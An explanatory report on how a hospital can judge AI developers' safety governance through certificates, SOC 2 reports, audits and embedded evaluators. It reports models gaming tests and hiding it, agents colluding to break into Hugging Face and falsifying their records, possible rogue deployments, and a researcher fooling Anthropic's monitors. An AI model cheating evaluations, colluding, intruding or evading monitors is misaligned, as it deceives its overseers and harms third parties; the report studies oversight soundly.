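The hospital first sends the developer a security questionnaire, which might cover whether the developer encrypts stored data, how quickly departing staff lose their access and when the developer last hired someone to attack its systems. The developer answers the questions itself. Many suppliers save time by publishing their answers to a standard questionnaire, such as the one kept by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes the company's business products as "evaluated" by the alliance's registry, but the badge on the same page is labelled "Level One Self-Assessment".

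A trust portal is a website where a supplier keeps its compliance documents. On OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, anyone can see the company's ISO/IEC 27001 security certificate, but only customers with an account can read its SOC 2 report. Anthropic also asks customers to request copies through its portal. Suppliers usually release SOC 2 reports under a confidentiality agreement because the reports describe their defences. A hospital that finds a serious weakness in a report may therefore be unable to warn other hospitals, which reduces the reputational pressure that Klein and Leffler described.

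The contract can turn some of the developer's claims into promises. OpenAI's *Security Measures* include a yearly review by an outside auditor and, at least once a year, a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the service. Customers can ask for summaries of both. The summaries would help the hospital judge the safety of its patients' records, but they wouldn't show how OpenAI decides that a model is ready for release.

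### What each document attests

The main documents differ in who issues them and what the issuer has checked.

| Document | Issuer | What the issuer checks | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | An accounting firm | Whether the supplier has designed suitable controls | A single date |
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm | Whether the controls also worked in practice | Usually 3 to 12 months |
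| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | Whether the company has a working system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks |
| AIUC-1 | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Whether an AI agent has certain safeguards and passes technical tests | One year, with new tests every quarter |

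A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule that a second engineer must approve every software change. For a Type II report, the accountants interview staff, watch procedures and inspect samples of records. The report lists their tests and any failures they found. A buyer can learn much more from it than from an ISO certificate, which typically gives little beyond the standard, the scope and the dates.

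Sampling finds common lapses but often misses rare ones. Suppose an accountant checks 25 software changes at random. If 5% of all changes lacked approval, the sample would include at least one of them 72% of the time. If only one change in 1,000 lacked approval, the accountant would have a 2.5% chance of finding it, even if that change let a thief in. EY CertifyPoint (2025), which certified Google's advertising business under ISO/IEC 27001, warned on the certificate that, because the assessment relied on samples, the certificate was "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company.

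The ISO/IEC 42001 standard dates from December 2023. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, says it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The company chooses its own controls and lists them in a statement of applicability, which a buyer should request along with the certificate.

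AIUC-1 is closer to a product test. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, describes more than 50 controls against dangers such as prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a text take over an agent that reads it. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 don't cover such dangers directly. But AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its systems to submit, and with which tools and data.

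Certifiers also work under different rules. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, forbids those who certify AI management systems from advising clients on how to pass. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to examine certifiers, repeats the ban on recommending "specific solutions". By contrast, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that AIUC's team finds the gaps in a client's safeguards and then helps to close them, in a process that typically takes four to eight weeks. This may well make the agent safer, but AIUC then tests safeguards that its own staff helped to design.

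### What do OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold?

OpenAI has a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates under both ISO standards. Its latest SOC 2 report runs from July 2025 to June 2026, with no gap after the previous report's period. It covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. Accountants can also examine a fifth category, processing integrity (whether a system handles data completely and accurately), but OpenAI doesn't list it.

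Buyers have to check that a document covers the product they want. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, six of which are within the scope of SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard. One of the six is ChatGPT for Healthcare, which the hospital might choose. But OpenAI's security page lists only three services under ISO/IEC 27001, and ChatGPT for Healthcare isn't one of them. One of the pages may be out of date, and the hospital can read the certificate to see whether the product is covered.

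Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports and both ISO certificates for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. In January 2025, it announced the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for managing AI risks (Anthropic, 2025). The certifier was Schellman, which the American accreditation board ANAB had approved for this work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also records the certificate, but it describes the standard in general terms and doesn't give the certificate's scope.

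Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Google Cloud also lists SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 for its Gemini service. These listings name products and don't mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models. None of the three companies lists AIUC-1, perhaps because it is aimed at firms that sell finished agents.

A hospital that uses a model through another company may see only that company's certificate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which offers customers access to Anthropic's Claude. A year later, auditors checked AWS again and reported no findings. They examined how AWS manages its services, so the result isn't evidence about Anthropic's release decisions.

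### Reading a scope statement

OpenAI publicly summarizes its ISO/IEC 42001 scope in one sentence. The sentence refers to a management system for its AI models and its consumer and business products, and gives OpenAI's role as "AI producer and AI provider". Such statements are usually short, but some are more precise. ServiceNow, a business software company, also gives the version and date of its statement of applicability, so a buyer can tell exactly which list of controls the auditor used.

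The first part of OpenAI's sentence is broad because it covers models as well as products, but the auditor certified the system for managing them, not the safety of any model. The second part may exclude an important activity, OpenAI's internal use of its own models, which sometimes begins before it sells them. The ISO vocabulary for AI separates organisations that produce or provide AI from those that use it, and the sentence doesn't mention OpenAI's role as a user. The word "models" might still include unreleased ones, so the hospital would have to ask whether it does.

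| Governance question | What the certificate tells the hospital |
|---|---|
| Is someone responsible for managing AI risks? | Yes |
| Does the company have a process for assessing risks, including those to outsiders? | Yes |
| Does it keep records and review its own process? | Yes, as far as the auditor's samples show |
| Did it follow its safety framework when it released a particular model? | No answer |
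| Does the system cover internal deployment? | Unclear from the scope |
| Are the capability thresholds strict enough? | No answer, because the company sets its own limits on acceptable risk |
| Can anyone stop a release against management's wishes? | No answer |
| Will the safety rules stay the same? | No, the company can change them if it follows its own process |

Anthropic's conduct illustrates the last row. In February 2026, when it was already certified, it dropped its pledge to pause, and it still lists the certificate. Nothing suggests that the auditor made a mistake. A company can loosen a safety rule through an orderly process, with a documented risk assessment and a named person who approved the change, and still meet the standard.

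The "yes" answers do have some value. A company that can't say who is responsible for a risk, or that keeps no record of its decisions, should fail the audit. Records of decisions also give later investigators something to examine.

### Do certified companies behave better?

Researchers have studied this question for older ISO standards that follow the same approach, such as ISO 14001, which covers environmental management. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,700 American industrial facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with air-pollution law. They tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join.

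David Levine and Michael Toffel found more mixed results for ISO 9001, a quality management standard designed to satisfy customers. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

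These studies give some reason to think that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reflects better management. But the researchers could check the certificates they studied against independent records of pollution inspections and injury claims. No outsider keeps a comparable record of how AI developers make release decisions, and ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have followed certified companies for long.

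Even if certified developers are better on average, the hospital learns little from a certificate when most serious suppliers have one. To use invented figures, suppose 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones would obtain it, and the hospital initially thinks its supplier is equally likely to be either. Seeing the certificate should raise its estimate that the supplier is careful from 50% to 54%, while finding it missing should lower the estimate to 20%. A buyer may therefore sensibly insist on a certificate and still learn little from receiving one. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have one, it can't help the hospital choose between them.

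Developers with certificates or SOC 2 reports have also had serious incidents. Anthropic had held its certificate for about 18 months when it disclosed, in July 2026, that its models had breached three organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, just after the period covered by its latest SOC 2 report ended. The next report will probably cover July, but it will be about the controls on services OpenAI sells, and the attack came from an internal test.

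### When an attestation is false

In March 2026, the pseudonymous writer DeepDelver accused the start-up Delve of faking compliance (*Delve*, 2026). Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and other audits. DeepDelver claimed that the company made up evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions for them and sent customers to firms that approved the reports without real checks.

Delve disputes this. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. Templates could explain shared wording, but they would be a poor explanation if different companies had identical test results. Several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms. They may have done so to protect their reputations, whether or not the claims were true.

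The published accounts rest largely on DeepDelver's material, so they don't independently confirm the alleged fraud. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the claims as unproven but warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be liable. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, sees a wider gap between what a report describes and what happens inside a supplier. Chio runs Coverbase, a company that helps buyers assess suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The accusations don't involve OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and are more relevant to a hospital that buys an application built on one of their models from a small company.

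An older, much better documented case involves the French company Poly Implant Prothèse, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. In a 2017 judgment, the European Court of Justice recorded that the certifier had made eight visits in ten years, all announced in advance, and had never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. An auditor can follow the usual procedure and still miss a fraud if the company chooses what the auditor sees.

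### A proposal to certify trustworthy AI

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing schemes leave buyers without a useful signal. They rated ten schemes, including laws, standards and labels. ISO/IEC 42001 received the top rating for independent assurance, coverage of an AI system's life cycle, and credibility. It received the lowest rating for evidence of real-world impact and for its value as a signal to the market. Bologa, by contrast, calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". Both assessments can be right, because a certificate may reassure buyers without helping them rank the certified companies.

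Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certificates with several levels, similar to the LEED ratings for green buildings. Certifiers would examine systems in use and report results that buyers could compare. The lowest level would rely on evidence that many companies already have, such as test results and incident records. Higher levels would require increasingly strong evidence that the system benefits people. For the hospital, this might mean a study of whether patients with AI-drafted discharge letters return to hospital less often.

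Such a certificate would be more useful than ISO/IEC 42001 for choosing a product, but it might add little information about the developer. Evidence that a product improves discharge letters, for example, doesn't show that the developer protects its models' weights. LEED also lets a building make up for weakness in one area with strength in another. If an AI certificate worked the same way, a developer with poor security could earn a high level because its product was beneficial. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want every level to require a minimum standard of risk control, and the scheme's value to a buyer concerned with governance would depend largely on how strict that minimum was.

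Any such scheme risks becoming a box-ticking exercise. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves observe that companies tend to treat a minimum standard as the goal and stop once they meet it. Higher levels would give them a reason to continue, but only if the required evidence is hard to produce without doing the work. Zeltser warns that companies can meet some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and society with documents alone.

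Standards may also lag behind the technology. If major models appear roughly every 110 days, as in the estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues, a developer will release about three between yearly audits. ISO/IEC 42001 addresses this by specifying a process and leaving the tests to the company, but for the same reason it can't show that a threshold is strict enough. A standard that named particular tests and pass marks would give buyers more information but go out of date sooner. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose revising the requirements for each level at regular intervals. AIUC's quarterly tests also partly address the problem, but Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so buyers need to ask for the latest test results separately.

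A third objection is that companies will choose lenient certifiers. Zeltser reports that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports. Accreditation gives buyers some protection, since they can check that a recognised board has approved the certifier, as ANAB approved Schellman. Papakonstantinou and colleagues would add public-interest oversight of certifiers and regular checks that they judge consistently. An overseer could give two certifiers the same developer's records and compare their grades. Different grades would show that at least one certifier was unreliable, though two certifiers who were both too lenient could still give matching grades.

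## What can outside reviewers with inside access establish?

A certificate does not show whether a developer followed its safety framework when it released a model, or how carefully it handles models it uses only internally. Outside reviewers might answer both questions if they could read the developer's records, test its unreleased models and question its staff. Several developers have begun to let outsiders do some of this, on terms that vary widely.

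### What an audit involves

Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a leading developer as a rigorous outside check based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, they might verify a claim that an outside team spent ten days attacking a model's safeguards, then evaluate whether ten days was enough.

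The proposed audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's hardware and decision-making as well as its software, because a model can do harm even if the company never sells it. One audit could serve every buyer, which would help a hospital that has no AI specialists.

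Audits can differ greatly in how much auditors take on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers know how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | What the auditors examine | What they take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | The best existing practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading developers |
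| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company tells them | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out significant deception | The fewest assumptions | Not yet feasible |

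Under the rule in the earlier example, no model above a certain biological threshold goes on sale until an outside team has tried and failed to get past its safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor might repeat some of the attacks and otherwise accept the developer's summary of the team's work. She could discover that the safeguards were weak, but probably not that the summary was false.

At AAL-2, she might also read the team's log and the minutes of the release meeting, then interview the people who were there. She would have a good chance of noticing an honest mistake or a skipped step, but she might still miss a careful forgery. At the higher levels, she would look for evidence the company couldn't easily fake, for instance by comparing the log with records of computing use. She wouldn't have enough evidence to rule out a significant deception until AAL-4.

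Higher levels generally take longer and cost more because the auditors check more claims themselves. Even a long audit can go out of date within days or weeks if the developer changes its models. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, adding reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. They also suggest that each audit report state the conditions under which its conclusions stop being valid.

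### Checking a developer against its own rules

A compliance review is narrower than a full audit because it checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* identifies six choices in designing such a review and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. The table below applies the six choices to the rule about biological risk, using illustrative answers that are not from the paper.

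| Choice | An undemanding review | A demanding review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | An accounting firm | Accountants together with specialists in attacking safeguards |
| What evidence do they use? | Documents that the developer selects | Records that the reviewers select, and private interviews |
| How do they judge compliance? | Yes or no for each rule | A reasoned judgment, with a list of rules too vague to judge |
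| What do they publish? | A statement that they carried out a review | Every serious breach, and how sure they are of each conclusion |
| What happens next? | Management considers the findings | The developer corrects serious breaches before it releases the model |
| When do they review? | Once a year | Before each major release and after serious incidents |

A reviewer's findings can depend on who chooses the evidence. A reviewer who picks test records at random will probably find a common lapse, but a developer that picks the records can leave out any that show lapses.

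Outside reviewers can prevent a breach if they do their review before the release, though the developer then has a reason to press for a quick answer. After the release, they can only tell the hospital about a breach that has already happened.

A compliance review also depends on how precisely the developer wrote its rules. If a developer promises "appropriate" testing, a reviewer must decide for herself what is appropriate before she can find a breach. She is then partly judging whether the rule is adequate, and the developer may reasonably object that it never agreed to her standard.

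The paper lists information-security risks, extra expense and damage to the company's reputation among the drawbacks of these reviews. For buyers, the risk to the company's reputation is partly a benefit. In the earlier extension of Klein and Leffler's model, reputation keeps a developer careful only if carelessness is likely enough to be discovered, and an honest review makes discovery more likely.

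### What have reviewers found?

Much of the published evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a version with fewer restrictions, and the model's raw written reasoning, and answered questions about its practices.

METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated on the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an error range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

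METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. These judgments relied partly on the general trend in AI and on test scores that OpenAI supplied, so a reader has to trust OpenAI for some of the evidence. A hospital that saw only the 11-hour estimate would think it was more precise than it is.

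METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and attempts to conceal it, and had told METR about incidents inside the company, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model that behaved better, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR could not settle that question by testing a model before release, because the answer depends on the company's internal systems.

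METR had deeper access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It could use the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and see non-public information about how the companies used them. It studied whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

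No customer could have reached these conclusions by testing a product. They are also more useful than a report on one model, because the danger comes partly from how a company uses and monitors its models. METR thinks such assessments could happen at regular intervals instead of only when a company releases something. But the main conclusions describe the four companies together, so they do little to help the hospital choose among them.

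As part of the project, a METR researcher also spent several weeks at Anthropic testing its defences by playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that watches for serious misbehaviour. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR found that current models still have to reason in written text on hard tasks, and concluded that they would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

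OpenAI arranged a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

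These exercises are good evidence that outsiders can find faults that a developer has missed. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers dealt with them. Such a review can make a product safer even if buyers never see the findings, but it helps them choose between products only if enough of the findings become public.

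### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It invited the outside researchers back twice, once after they questioned how it had assembled the data and once after they noted that the data were incomplete. They worked with about 285 of the agents' records on the first two visits, and the third brought the total to about 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

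They concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The attack seemed to be aimed more at learning how their test was scored than at stealing the answers.

The main limit was the investigation's scope. OpenAI set the dates it would cover. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The researchers could therefore describe in some detail how the agents behaved, but they could not judge whether OpenAI had handled the incident well, which matters more to a hospital interested in safety governance.

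Another difficulty was that many of the records were extremely long, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made mistakes and sometimes played down bad behaviour. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they noticed no specific case. Some of the attacking agents had also falsified small parts of their own records.

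The reviewers also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They said this concern had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The six days at OpenAI were a short inquiry. METR has since said that a full investigation should trace the misbehaviour to its causes, possibly to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's remedies would address them. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reports, and that a shorter inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner.

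### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would do the same. These reviewers are called embedded evaluators because they work inside the developer for a time. In October, METR proposed that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee working on similar questions.

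On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive or work against the people in charge of them.
- METR would study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire develops tools for analysing what happens inside a model.

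OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September. The table below combines the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Some details come from press reports. A dash means that these sources give no detail.

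| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December 2026 | – |
| Systems open to review | Agreed models, some of them unreleased, with relevant code, data and monitoring records | Versions of the model from one training run, with records of training, tests and monitoring | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
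| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest others | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | – |
| Redaction | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
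| Publication | Two reports, which can explain how redactions limit the conclusions | Findings, after redaction | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics objected that this was not what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained that OpenAI decides much of what the reviewers can see and sets different terms for each. It also drew attention to a footnote in which OpenAI accepted that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.)

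Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thought that only two of the four reviewers could really talk to employees and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's workplace messaging service. She argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that staff can tell reviewers what they are missing. If an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who thinks her manager rushed a test may not want to talk to Apollo if OpenAI has to be told first.

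OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak knew from experience what outside investigators need, but he is not a neutral witness because OpenAI dismissed him. The dismissals don't by themselves show why OpenAI narrowed the access.

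OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said reviewers can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements on things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that the company was already giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

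Each side is partly right. The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its promise so far. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The lack of standards explains why the terms might be uneven, but not why reviewers need OpenAI's permission to talk to a particular engineer. But these reviewers will see training records and unreleased models that outsiders have rarely seen. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations and the work they will do, but insists that the arrangement falls short of the pledge.

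There is some evidence that reviewers can gain more access over time. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators a much larger set of records for their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI and Transluce have also agreed that they intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed to each request. If a future list shows fewer refusals, that will be better evidence of growing access than OpenAI's stated intentions.

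It is too early to judge the programme by its results. Transluce was due to start in early December 2026, so if it uses its full six weeks, it will finish in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Apollo had not announced a start date, and its work will take four months.

### Who decides what the public reads?

A reviewer may see a lot but be unable to publish it. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer monitors its internal agents properly. Suppose also that a review would find a serious fault at 60% of the developers that don't, and would never report a fault that wasn't there. If the reviewer can publish everything, a clean report raises the hospital's estimate from 50% to 71%. If developers secretly remove half of the serious findings, a clean report raises it only to 59%. If they remove all of the serious findings, every report is clean and the estimate stays at 50%.

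Suppose the developer can still remove findings, but the reviewer can state that a redaction affected its conclusions. A clean report without such a statement again raises the estimate to 71%. If the report includes the statement, the hospital knows not to rely on it and can ask the developer about the redaction. The statement doesn't prove a fault, because careful developers have secrets too.

Until recently, OpenAI's contracts gave it much stronger control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements that required reviewers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The agreements also treated results from unreleased models as confidential. If OpenAI had shelved a model because a test showed it was too dangerous to sell, the public might never have learned why.

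METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a similar arrangement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding with them that they would check only for confidential information, and METR said their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also defended the arrangement as a good way to try out methods before anyone builds a formal system.

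The terms did not improve steadily. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the basic scope and terms. The researchers were still able to state at the top of their report that, apart from removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In the overlapping monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expected more openness in future.

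Apollo's terms are better than the earlier ones in this respect. OpenAI can remove evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects the conclusion and readers' ability to assess it. Apollo's terms also restrict it to publishing what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that her team had skipped a test, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a gap in the records. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings.

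Transluce controls the content of its report and can say whether redactions affected its conclusions, but it can't publish results on internal-only models. This is a serious loss for buyers, who can test released models themselves but not internal ones. The unpublished results may still have some effect inside OpenAI, because its Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version. The hospital wouldn't know whether those results were alarming, and would have to hope that the committee acts on them if they were.

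### Why developers hold back

OpenAI has reasons to limit access, because a reviewer with full access could copy a model's weights or take valuable methods to a competitor. Reuters found, in the report carried by CNA, that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

A developer already trusts its own employees with much of this information, so a few reviewers add little to the number of people who have it. But a good reviewer, unlike an employee, works with several developers. Brundage and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a reviewer who has seen how one company prevents a problem can help another do the same. The first company, however, may see this as a leak of its information.

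Some precautions reduce the risk without narrowing what reviewers can learn. In the monitoring exercise, researchers from METR and Redwood used OpenAI-supplied devices that never left the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team would rely on those members for that evidence.

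They also suggest having AI systems summarise records that are too sensitive for reviewers to read. But AI analysts made repeated mistakes in the Hugging Face investigation, where the researchers could check some of the originals. A summary that nobody outside the company can check would be even weaker evidence, particularly if the company also chose the model that wrote it.

Other restrictions hinder reviewers more and do less to protect secrets. OpenAI can screen visiting reviewers for conflicts of interest and keep their notes on site, so it is hard to see why it must also approve their conversations with employees. It may fear that an employee would reveal a secret unrelated to the review. But it already has the right to remove such a secret from the published report, which would deal with most of that risk without restricting whom the reviewers meet.

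### What does a reader of the public report learn?

The hospital will normally see only what the reviewers publish. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI suggests that a useful report specifies which claim the test was meant to examine. This also helps buyers, because they can easily mistake a careful finding on one claim for approval of the whole company. The earlier questions (whether a rule exists, whether the developer follows it, whether it is adequate and whether it will last) each need different evidence.

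Public reviews add a little to what the developer publishes about whether a rule exists. The hospital can read the safety framework itself, but reviewers can confirm practices that the framework may barely mention. For example, METR saw that real monitoring systems at the companies it studied had caught many cases of harmful behaviour.

Outside reviews offer less evidence on whether the developer follows its own rules. METR's evaluation gives some support to one decision, that GPT-5.6 Sol was below a particular threshold, but none of the reviews described here checked compliance with a whole framework. The four new assessments won't fill this gap, because they concentrate on models' behaviour and on systems for detecting it. A hospital probably couldn't learn from any of them whether a release committee read the test results or whether a thief could reach the weights.

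Public reviews are most useful for judging whether safeguards are adequate. METR's researcher fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, which readers could not have learned from Anthropic's policies. Readers also learned why current models would find it hard to do the same. Transluce's report may similarly show whether OpenAI's tests for deception miss important cases. The hospital should check whether the developer corrected any faults and whether the reviewers went back to confirm the corrections, which they had not done in the monitoring exercise at OpenAI.

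Reviews provide very little evidence about whether the rules will last. METR's reassuring conclusion about rogue deployments applied to the agents it studied in early 2026, and METR expected the danger to grow within months. A three-year contract would continue for almost three years after a six-week assessment ended. The hospital could ask for a clause requiring the developer to readmit reviewers each year on terms at least as broad as before, and to tell customers if it denies reviewers any access they previously had.

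## Can a reviewer chosen or paid by the developer be trusted?

A developer that hires a reviewer can usually hire a different one next time. A reviewer that wants to keep the work therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks for a favourable report.

Suppose a review firm expects to earn $10 million in future profit from a developer, and an honest but harsh report would raise its chance of losing that business by 30 percentage points. Honesty would then cost the firm $3 million on average. But other clients may leave if they find out that the firm was lenient. If that would cost the firm $40 million and has a 5% chance of happening, leniency costs $2 million on average, so the firm earns more by being lenient. At a 10% chance, the average cost of leniency rises to $4 million, and honesty becomes the better choice. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that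 reputation keeps a reviewer honest only if someone is likely enough to discover the leniency, the same weakness it has in Klein and Leffler's argument about sellers.

### How little can an honest certifier reveal?

A certifier can leave buyers uninformed without lying. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) studies a single certifier that can discover a seller's quality. The certifier announces a fee and a rule for what it will publish, and it always follows the rule.

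As in the earlier example, developers' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the hospital pays in proportion to the score it expects, but this time developers can't prove their own scores. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its most profitable fee is 25. Only developers above 50 buy a certificate, and the hospital assumes that the others average 25. A developer at exactly 50 is left with 25 whether or not it buys one. Half of the developers pay, so the certifier earns 12.5 per developer in the market.

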